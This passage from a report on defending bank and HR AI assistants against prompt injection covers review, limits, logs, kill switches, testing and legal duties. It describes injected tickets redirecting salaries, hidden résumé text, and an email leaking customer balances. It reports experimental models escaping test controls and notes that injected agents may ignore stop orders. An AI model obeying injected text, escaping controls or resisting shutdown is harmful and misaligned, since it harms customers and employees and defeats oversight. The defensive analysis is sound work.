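In Mintz's *The Risks of AI Prompt Injections in the Workplace*, employment lawyer Kevin Kim calls meaningful human review "hands-down the most important safeguard" but says it works only if reviewers know what to look for. Even a trained reviewer can miss an attack if the application shows her only the assistant's summary.

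The table shows what the application should display if an injected ticket makes a payroll assistant request a new salary account for a manager.

| What the reviewer sees | Where the application gets it | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action and values | The tool call | A ticket about a payslip has led to a change of bank account |
| The present account | The payroll record | The manager already has a working account |
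| The author of the new account number | The ticket system | Another employee supplied it |
| Whether the manager has confirmed | The confirmation system | She hasn't |

None of this comes from text the model wrote. If the reviewer first reads a manipulated model's faulty explanation, like those in Roy and colleagues' tests, she may find the request plausible. The application could leave out the explanation, or show it only after she has seen the rest.

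People also tend to rely too much on a computer's advice, which psychologists call automation bias. Participants in the hiring experiment cited in *BiasLab* did so when choosing between applicants, a task that leaves room for opinion. A reviewer might do better with a factual question, such as whether the manager has confirmed her new account.

Frequent approvals are also a problem because people are likely to stop reading each request carefully. If a clerk approves 400 requests a week and an attacker is behind one in 10,000, she would see a malicious request about once every 25 weeks, after approving thousands of honest ones.

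No published study appears to have measured how often bank or payroll staff catch an injected request at this stage, but evidence from phishing suggests that many would miss it. When the attackers in Microsoft's university case sent a fake health notice to 500 people at one organisation, about 10% reported it. Others may have recognised the email as fake and deleted it, so the share who recognised it may be higher.

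An employer can test its reviewers by occasionally adding a harmless false request and recording whether they reject it. It can also use code to block requests that break a clear rule, such as an account change without confirmation, so that reviewers have fewer requests to check.

### What US banks have changed

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) described new limits on the agents that large and mid-sized US banks had built for their own use. The banks were responding to an incident in July, not to prompt injection. Experimental OpenAI models had escaped the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests and got into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

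The incidents hadn't affected any bank, but several banks set up teams to look for similar weaknesses in their own systems. The report relies on unnamed sources, and some details come from only one of them. It describes these changes:

- Banks are restricting agents' credentials and the systems they can reach.
- They are limiting how long agents can work and how much they can do.
- They are keeping passwords, activity records and security controls out of agents' reach.
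- They are reviewing ways to disconnect an agent and testing what would replace it.

One source told Reuters that the July episode showed written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions, according to the longer version in Hindustan Times. The same applies to prompt injection, but the OpenAI models got out by exploiting software vulnerabilities, whereas an injected agent can do harm with tools the bank has given it. Restricting what agents can do with those tools therefore helps more against injection than separating the agents from other systems.

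### Limits on money and records

Limits reduce the loss when every other control has failed:

largest loss = value allowed per day × days until someone stops the agent

Suppose a payroll assistant can change at most five salary accounts a day and the employer notices an attack after two days. The attacker could divert ten salaries, which would cost about $79,000 at the average loss in the FBI's old figures. Without the limit, the attacker could change every account in the company before anyone noticed.

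A limit on how many records an assistant can open works the same way. A help-desk assistant normally needs one employee's file for each ticket. If it can open only 50 files an hour, copying 5,000 would take 100 hours. The limit has to cover all of the assistant's sessions together, or an attacker could spread the copying over many tickets.

Limits for each customer don't stop an attacker who takes a little from many people. A bank should also count payments by recipient, since 40 customers whose assistants all pay the same new account in one day would be suspicious even if each payment is small.

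Future EU rules will require payment providers to offer spending limits, according to A&O Shearman's *European Council and Parliament reach provisional agreement on EU payments package*. The Paypers expects most of the package to apply only from late 2028 or 2029, but a bank can set limits for its own assistant now. It should choose a low default because many customers won't change it.

### Logs that an agent can't alter

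The payment or payroll system should write the log, because an injected agent that can edit its own records could remove the evidence. One way to expose changes is to link the entries:

*h*ᵢ = H(*e*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *e*ᵢ is the new entry and H is a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint. Each fingerprint depends on the one before, so changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. If the company keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere else, an investigator can detect the change.

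Banks told Reuters little about the format of their logs. In the longer version of the Reuters report, one source listed the basic contents as the systems an agent accessed, the actions it took and whether a person approved them. An investigator of a prompt injection attack would also need to know which outside texts the model read, who wrote them and which version of the model was running.

The log should also include what the assistant displayed to the user, because a bank would need this to trace a message like Blue41's. The log contains a lot of personal data, so access to it must be restricted at least as strictly as access to the original records.

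### Spotting an injected agent

Some attacks become visible only when a company combines records from several systems. Microsoft describes a case where someone created a rule in an employee's inbox and changed that employee's salary account on the same day. Either event alone might be innocent. A company with an AI assistant can look for similar pairs, such as a ticket from one employee followed by a change to another employee's record.

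US banks are also studying how to detect an agent that starts using a human employee's credentials, according to Hindustan Times. Detection is easier when agents have their own accounts, because the bank then knows which login each one should use.

Monitoring is weak against payroll fraud because an injected change of bank account may look exactly like a legitimate one, and the attacker needs only one such change. It works better against bulk copying of records or repeated attempts, which leave a pattern.

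### Shutting an agent down

To stop an agent reliably, a company has to revoke its credentials, because a model compromised by prompt injection might not follow an instruction to stop. If the agent shares a login with a clerk or other software, revoking that login would lock them out too, which is another reason to give the agent its own account.

The agent may also have started other processes that continue without it. The kill switches that US banks are reviewing are meant to disconnect the agent and find those processes. The company should hold any pending payments or record changes, since the attacker may have initiated some of them.

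A business can more easily decide to shut down an agent if it can manage without it. One source told Reuters that banks are testing backups for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews. For payroll, the simplest fallback may be to pay everyone into the account used last month and handle recent changes by hand. A bank's app can show the ordinary list of transactions while its assistant is unavailable.

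These controls can't recover money that has already been sent. A short delay before the first payment to a new account gives the company time to act, and few employees would mind waiting a week for a new salary account to take effect.

### What to ask of suppliers

Many HR departments buy their AI tools and can't inspect the code. In Mintz's discussion, Kim suggests asking suppliers how they detect injections, hidden text and text inside images, how they handle the employer's data, and what bias tests and audits they run. These questions are useful, but most concern detection, which attackers can often evade.

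A buyer should also ask what the product can do after detection fails. The contract could require the supplier to:

- provide a list of every tool the agent can call and the permissions behind each one
- give notice before it changes the model or adds a tool
- allow the customer to test the product with simulated attacks
- hand over complete logs after an incident
- report incidents within a fixed time

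Small employers may lack the bargaining power to get all of this. They can still leave the tools that change records switched off and change the default settings, which in ServiceNow's case let agents recruit one another.

### Testing before release and after each model change

Testers can check the controls in this section without the model by calling each tool directly and attempting actions the tool should refuse, such as reading another employee's payslip, sending a reset code to an unregistered address or changing the payee after approval. The results don't depend on whether an injection happens to fool the model. Any forbidden action that succeeds is a bug to fix before release.

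A second round of tests should attack the whole application, including its model, through every place where outsiders can add text. Positive Security advises testing for traditional web vulnerabilities as well, because one turned an injection at its bank into code running in the customer's session. Testers should be able to adapt their attacks, and should use a copy of the system that contains invented records and is cut off from the real one.

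The company should repeat these tests after adding a tool or a new source of text, and whenever the model changes, because models differ greatly in which attacks they resist. Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work for a US bank regulator, told Reuters that agents can behave after release in ways that testing didn't reveal. A company could therefore start with low limits and raise them as it gathers evidence from real use.

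EU banks already have to test their payment authentication periodically and have independent experts audit it. A bank that adds an assistant could include it in the same audit.

### Matching the controls to the attacks

The table applies these controls to a bank assistant that pays uploaded invoices and an HR assistant that handles payroll tickets.

| Application | Control | Attack it stops | Remaining gap |
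|---|---|---|---|
| Bank assistant | Its own account, which can only prepare payments | An injected order to change the customer's phone number | It can still prepare a payment to the attacker |
| Bank assistant | Approval code tied to the amount and payee | A payment altered after the customer approves it | The customer approves the wrong payee without reading, or an exemption applies |
| Bank assistant | Name check on the payee | The supplier's name with the attacker's account number | The attacker has an account in a similar name |
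| Bank assistant | Daily limits by customer and recipient | Repeated payments to the same attacker | One payment below the limit |
| Bank assistant | Log of everything it displays | None directly, but the bank can trace a fake login message | The customer may already have lost money |
| Payroll assistant | No permission to change bank accounts | An injected order to redirect a salary | The assistant persuades a clerk to make the change |
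| Payroll assistant | Call to the employee on a number already on file | A false request in the employee's name | The attacker controls that phone, or the clerk skips the call |
| Payroll assistant | List of changed accounts before payday | An unconfirmed change, whoever or whatever made it | The payroll manager approves the list without checking it |
| Payroll assistant | Hourly limit on employee files | Theft of the whole payroll file in one go | Slow copying, or theft of one sensitive file |
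| Payroll assistant | Shutdown, with last month's accounts as the fallback | Further changes after someone notices the attack | Salaries that have already gone out |

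## What do financial, data protection and employment rules require?

Banks and employers must secure their systems, protect personal data and treat applicants lawfully. Most of the rules that impose these duties don't mention prompt injection, but a regulator will take an interest when an injection causes a bank or employer to break them. Many of the rules already apply as of December 2026, but the EU's duties for high-risk AI and Colorado's new law on automated decisions start in 2027.

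### Keeping systems secure

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. It requires them to find weaknesses in their technology, detect unusual activity, test their systems and control the risks from suppliers. Detailed standards under DORA require firms to give each user only the access the job needs. These rules do not exempt software built on a language model, so a bank would find it hard to justify an assistant whose service account can open every customer's records, even if no attack had occurred.

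DORA also gives EU banks some of the contract terms that a small employer would have to bargain for. Suppliers must agree to help when an incident affects their service, and suppliers that support critical functions must allow audits.

The New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) regulates banks, insurers and other financial firms that hold a state licence. Its *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) tightened the department's cybersecurity rules, known as Part 500, in stages that ended in November 2025. Firms must limit each user's access, review access rights at least once a year, keep logs and use multi-factor authentication.

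In May 2026 NYDFS published best practices for periods of higher risk, along with a letter about AI models that can find software flaws quickly. The practices include restricting and validating inputs before certain processes run. *NYDFS issues guidance in a heightened cybersecurity environment* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Data Protection Report, suggests that NYDFS probably had prompt injection in mind. Validation works well for a date or an account number but does much less for free text. Positive Security's testers, for example, got past both the length and character limits on payment references.

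NYDFS describes the list as advice that adds no new requirements. But Sidley's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Coordinated Guidance on Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the department has cited earlier letters in consent orders, the settlements that end its enforcement cases. Data Protection Report advises firms to record why they rejected a recommended measure, because an undocumented decision is harder to defend.

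The US Safeguards Rule covers financial companies that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees, such as mortgage brokers, tax preparers and non-bank lenders. Banks follow similar guidelines from their own regulators. The rule requires a written risk assessment, limits on access, logs of users' activity and oversight of suppliers. Unless a company monitors its systems continuously, it must also run a penetration test every year and scan for publicly known vulnerabilities every six months. These scans look for faulty software, but an injection can work through a document reader with no known bug, so a lender could pass every scan without testing whether a loan application can steer its AI assistant.

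### Managing model risk

Banks have long had to check the statistical models they use to estimate figures such as credit losses. For fifteen years US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026), and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation joined in issuing it.

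SR 26-2 is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that they validate a model before its first use, monitor it afterwards, and have independent experts question its design, with the most effort going to the models that matter most. It also recommends validating models they buy, even if the vendor won't share the code.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, although regulators can act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

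Many applications combine both kinds of model. Suppose a language model reads an applicant's payslip and passes the income to a conventional credit-scoring model. SR 26-2 covers the scoring model but not the language model. If hidden text in the payslip raises the income figure, the scoring model will work as designed and still approve a bad loan. The guidance counts input quality as part of a model's risk, so a careful validator should ask how the bank obtained the income figure and whether an applicant could have changed it.

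Guidelines from Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), cover every kind of AI. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) reports that MAS issued them on 7 October and that they apply to all financial institutions. Firms must meet the first part, on oversight and risk assessment, from 7 October 2027, and the rest, on controls such as testing, human oversight and cybersecurity, by 7 October 2028. MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents.

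A bank in Singapore remains accountable for a chatbot that leaks data, even if another company built it, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026). Singapore's guidelines let firms rely on basic policies for uses where failure is unlikely to cause serious harm, such as drafting emails or summarising meeting notes. That makes sense for a tool that only receives what an employee types. But an assistant that drafts replies to outside emails and can search internal files has the access that made EchoLeak possible, so a bank shouldn't classify it by its purpose alone.

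Singapore's regulator has also come closest to addressing prompt injection directly. Its November 2025 consultation paper listed the attack among the risks of generative AI, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight, risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025).

### High-risk AI in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, which include filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and assessing people's creditworthiness. Tools for detecting financial fraud are exempt from the credit category. A bank assistant that only answers questions about transactions normally isn't high-risk, although an injection could turn it into a phishing tool.

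Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The Act doesn't name prompt injection, but this wording describes it quite well. A hidden instruction in a résumé exploits a weakness in the model, and the applicant has permission to submit a résumé but not to set the score.

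It is less clear whether Article 15 covers data injection. If an applicant openly lists a job she never held, the model reads the claim correctly but reaches the wrong result because the claim is false. A court might well see that as ordinary dishonesty rather than an attack on the system. Hidden keywords are harder to classify because they may be true, even though the applicant has concealed them from the recruiter.

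Most of these duties fall on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. An employer or bank that uses the system must monitor how it works, keep its logs for at least six months, tell applicants that it is in use and assign trained people to oversee it. Banks can meet part of the monitoring duty through the governance rules they already follow.

None of these duties applies yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amendment delaying parts of the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment moved the start date for high-risk uses such as employment and credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026), which warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause.

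### Personal data and automated decisions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to nearly every application in this report that handles the data of people in the EU. It requires organisations to take security measures appropriate to the risk, given current technology and costs. Organisations that don't can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

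Whether a company's safeguards are appropriate depends on what it could reasonably have known. Security agencies and AI developers now warn publicly that filters don't reliably stop prompt injection. A company that gave an assistant access to its whole payroll file and relied on a filter would therefore struggle to argue that it had done enough. Limiting the assistant to one employee's record per ticket would give the company a much better case, even if an attacker obtained that record.

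The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes without meaningful human involvement, if they have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Its introductory text gives the examples of automatically refusing online credit and recruiting without human intervention. A company may make such decisions only if a law allows them, the person explicitly consents, or they are necessary for a contract. In the last two cases, the person must be able to give their own view, contest the result and have a human step in.

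A company can't avoid this rule by having an employee click "approve". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning may apply to a résumé score that recruiters nearly always follow.

### When an injection becomes a reportable breach

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, destruction, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to it. The table applies this definition to attacks from earlier sections.

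| What the injection does | Is it a personal data breach? |
|---|---|
| Makes an assistant send customers' balances to an outsider | Yes |
| Makes an assistant copy one employee's salary into another employee's ticket | Yes, even though the data stays inside the company |
| Changes the bank account in an employee's payroll record | Yes, because it alters personal data without permission |
| Makes a bank's assistant show a customer a fake login request | Not by itself, but it becomes one if an attacker uses the stolen login to see the account |
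| Moves an applicant up a ranking | Probably not, because no personal data leaks, though the decision may still be unfair |

The organisation must notify its data protection authority unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. It must also inform the people affected if the risk to them is high. It must keep a record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

For banks, DORA adds shorter deadlines for reporting "major" incidents. The European Banking Authority's *Joint Technical Standards on major incident reporting* proposed the time limits, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation that supports DORA regulation* sets out when each one starts.

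Suppose a fraudster emails a bank in the EU that also has a branch licensed in New York. Hidden text in the email makes a staff assistant send the names, addresses and balances of 3,000 customers, including some at the New York branch, to an outside address. The bank then takes these steps:

1. At 10:00 on Monday, the security team confirms that customer data has left.
2. At 16:00, the bank classifies the incident as major under DORA and decides that it is also reportable in New York.
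3. At 19:00, the bank sends its first report to its financial supervisor.

This table shows the deadlines that follow.

| Deadline | What the bank must send | Who receives it | How the time runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 20:00 | First DORA report | Financial supervisor | 4 hours from classification, and normally no more than 24 hours from when the bank learned of the incident |
| Thursday 10:00 | GDPR notification | Data protection authority | 72 hours from when the bank learned of the breach |
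| Thursday 16:00 | Part 500 notice | NYDFS | 72 hours from when the bank determined that a reportable incident had occurred |
| Thursday 19:00 | Intermediate DORA report | Financial supervisor | 72 hours from the first report |
| One month after the latest intermediate report | Final DORA report | Financial supervisor | From that report |

The intermediate DORA report is due within 72 hours of the bank submitting the first one, so sending the first report early brings that deadline forward. The bank also has to tell affected customers without undue delay, because the risk to them is probably high once a fraudster has their addresses and balances.

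The hardest decision, at 16:00, is whether to classify the incident as major. An incident that affects a bank's critical services is major if someone gained malicious, unauthorised access to its systems that may lead to data loss. Here the attacker never logged in, and the assistant used permissions the bank had given it. The bank could argue that there was no unauthorised access, but a supervisor would probably disagree, because the attacker used the bank's own system to get data he had no right to see.

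The incident can also count as major if it crosses two other thresholds. One is damage to the confidentiality of critical data that affects the bank's business or its ability to comply with regulations. Another is a cost of more than €100,000. Investigating a leak involving 3,000 customers could easily cost that much, so the bank may have to report the incident regardless of the argument about access.

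Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide for insurance agents, explains that a firm must report an event to the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) if the event affects the firm and requires notice to a government body, or if it is reasonably likely to do material harm to an important part of the firm's operations. Ransomware in a material part of the firm's systems is also reportable, and an attack on a supplier can be. If a bank's New York branch has to notify another authority, it will therefore usually have to notify NYDFS too.

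Other organisations have fewer deadlines. An ordinary EU employer whose HR assistant leaked the same kind of data would report only under the GDPR. If a software supplier ran the assistant, the supplier would have to tell the employer without undue delay, and the employer's 72-hour reporting deadline would start when it learned of the leak. A US company under the Safeguards Rule has up to 30 days to notify the FTC if the breach involves unencrypted data on at least 500 consumers. US banks must report incidents that seriously disrupt their operations within 36 hours, but data theft that causes no such disruption may not count.

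In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline for reporting a data breach to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when the risk to people is high.

The deadlines are hard to meet without good logs. Authorities want to know roughly how many people the breach affected and which data it exposed, and the bank can answer only if it recorded what the assistant opened and sent. The GDPR lets the bank supply these details in stages. *Incident Reporting*, a compliance guide, notes that DORA also requires firms to record incidents that aren't major.

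### Discrimination in automated hiring

Employment rules focus on whether a résumé screener treats people fairly, and no law in this area was written to stop applicants from fooling one. The rules still affect what an employer can do about hidden text in a résumé.

The main US case is Mobley v. Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black, disabled man in his 40s, sued the HR software company in February 2023, according to People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026). He alleges that Workday's screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, disability and age. The case may decide who is responsible when a vendor's software rejects job applicants, though it doesn't involve prompt injection.

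The court has accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, the judge relied heavily on how much of the decision the software made, because employers had plausibly delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates. By that reasoning, a vendor whose filter automatically rejects résumés with hidden text is more exposed to liability than one whose filter only shows them to a recruiter.

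In May 2025 the court let the age claim against Workday proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over nationwide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). The claim alleges disparate impact, meaning that a rule treats everyone the same but harms one group much more than others without a good enough reason. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, and two federal appeals courts had taken that view, according to HR Dive. The judge disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2026).

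In June the judge also let some claims under California law proceed. People of Color in Tech reports that she ruled the state's law didn't cover applicants outside California who were seeking jobs elsewhere.

None of these rulings finds that Workday discriminated. *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* (Bussing, 2026) explains that a court deciding a motion to dismiss considers whether someone would have a legal claim if everything in the complaint were true. Bussing summarises the court's order of 6 March as "not much, carry on".

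Hidden text could also push older applicants down the list if younger applicants use it more often and the screener can't resist it. Nobody appears to have measured this, and the hireEZ study doesn't report applicants' ages.

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to tools that score or classify applicants and substantially assist or replace human judgement. An employer must have had the tool independently audited for bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but doesn't test whether the tool can be fooled.

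An audit of this kind would probably also miss unfair rejections for hidden text. Suppose an employer would normally shortlist 20% of applicants from each of two groups of 1,000 people, but its filter wrongly rejects one person from the first group and ten from the second before scoring. The selection rates become 19.98% and 19.8%, a ratio of 0.99. US regulators traditionally become concerned when the ratio is below 0.8. The audit would therefore show almost no disparity, even though the filter wrongly rejected ten times as many people from the second group.

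California's civil rights regulations on automated hiring took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law to screening software, treat vendors that do the screening as the employer's agents, and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Separate privacy regulations on automated decisions apply from 1 January 2027. They cover larger businesses that let software make significant decisions about people without real human involvement, and require notice, an explanation on request and, in some cases, a way to opt out.

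Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it. The law protects job applicants and employees who live in Colorado, according to Proskauer's *Colorado’s AI Law Gets Major Rewrite* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) lists the new law's main subjects as transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review.

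The required explanations may be wrong if an injection has succeeded, because a manipulated model can output false reasons for its decision. An employer that copies those reasons into a notice could unintentionally mislead the applicant.

Prompt injection can affect workplace investigations as well as hiring. Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* gives the example of an employee who hides instructions in a workplace complaint so that an AI summary describes the allegations as credible. Someone under investigation could also submit a document containing instructions for the AI to ignore contradictory evidence. Someone could lose their job because of these attacks, and an investigator who reads only the summary might never notice them.

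### Rejecting an applicant for hidden text

US employers can generally reject an applicant for trying to manipulate their software, because discrimination law protects characteristics such as race, age and disability, not dishonesty. They face more legal risk if they forgive some applicants and reject others for the same thing, or if their detector makes more mistakes about one protected group. Disability deserves particular care because accessible documents can contain image descriptions that a screen reader speaks aloud but the page doesn't show, and a crude detector might mistake them for planted text.

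In the EU, a filter that rejects applicants without human involvement would probably fall under the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The employer would need one of the permitted grounds, and "necessary for a contract" is a weak one when a recruiter could check the few flagged résumés by hand. The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate and used fairly, and an employer would find it hard to show either for an unverified note that someone tried to cheat.

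Automatic rejection is unfair even where it is legal, because about one flag in seven was wrong in the hireEZ study and even a correct flag doesn't prove intent. It also isn't needed to protect the ranking. If the screener scores only the text a person can see, hidden text gains the applicant nothing, and rejecting her only punishes the attempt. An employer may reasonably not want to hire someone who tried to cheat, but it should first make sure that she did.

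A fair process could work like this:

1. The job advertisement warns applicants that the employer checks for hidden text and may reject people who use it.
2. The screener scores the visible text, and the application saves the original file with a picture of each page.
3. A recruiter looks at every flagged passage and discards obvious accidents.
4. The recruiter asks the applicant to explain anything that looks deliberate.
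5. The recruiter applies the same standard to everyone and records the reason for the decision.

The original file matters because a plain-text copy doesn't show which words the applicant hid. The Ohio Employer Law Blog advises employers who find an injection to stop the affected process, preserve the evidence and logs, and work out what the AI changed or recommended. It also advises against letting AI reject applicants by itself. Mintz recommends keeping records of tests and decisions in case someone challenges a hiring decision.

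A vendor that detects hidden text should be careful about sharing its findings. If it marked an applicant as a cheat in every customer's system, one mistaken flag could keep her out of many jobs, and she would have little chance of finding out why.

### Do the existing rules suffice?

The table shows how directly each rule deals with prompt injection.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | How it applies to prompt injection |
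|---|---|---|
| DORA | In force | Through general duties on security, testing and incident reporting |
| New York's Part 500 | In force | Through general security duties; recent advice recommends validating inputs |
| US Safeguards Rule | In force | Through general security duties |
| US model risk guidance, SR 26-2 | Current, but not enforceable | It excludes generative and agentic AI |
| Singapore's AI guidelines | Apply in stages from October 2027 | They cover all AI, and the 2025 consultation paper named prompt injection |
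| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Apply from 2 December 2027 | They require resistance to manipulated inputs without using the term |
| GDPR | In force | Through general duties on security, automated decisions and breaches |
| New York City's audit law | In force | It requires a bias audit but no security test |
| California's rules on automated decisions | Civil rights rules in force; privacy rules apply from January 2027 | Mainly by protecting people from unfair decisions |
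| Colorado's SB 26-189 | Applies from January 2027 unless a court delays it | Mainly through notice, records and human review |

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell argues that SR 26-2's footnote doesn't exempt banks' generative AI from supervision, because the general expectations for risk management still apply to it. General duties also cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet. A regulation that listed today's injection techniques would soon be out of date, and some banks would treat the list as all they had to do.

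The first argument that the rules leave gaps is that they lack detail. US regulators planned to ask for comments on banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. CRA, a consulting firm, also sees regulators in different countries moving further apart. A bank with offices in New York, Frankfurt and Singapore has to satisfy three sets of expectations, and the US guidance sets no standard for how much testing an assistant needs.

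The rules work best for stolen data. A bank that leaks customer records has to report it and may face a fine, whether the attacker used a stolen password or a prompt injection in an email. The rules do less when an injection misleads someone without exposing any data. Regulators may never learn of a fake login request in a bank's app if no customer falls for it, so other banks may not hear about the weakness.

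The gap is widest in hiring. An honest applicant who misses an interview because a rival planted text in a résumé to trick the screening software has usually not suffered a data breach or discrimination. Under notice and explanation rules, she may learn that software scored her résumé, but not that a rival's résumé tricked the software. Only the employer can find that out, and until the AI Act's high-risk duties begin, no rule in the table clearly requires it to check.
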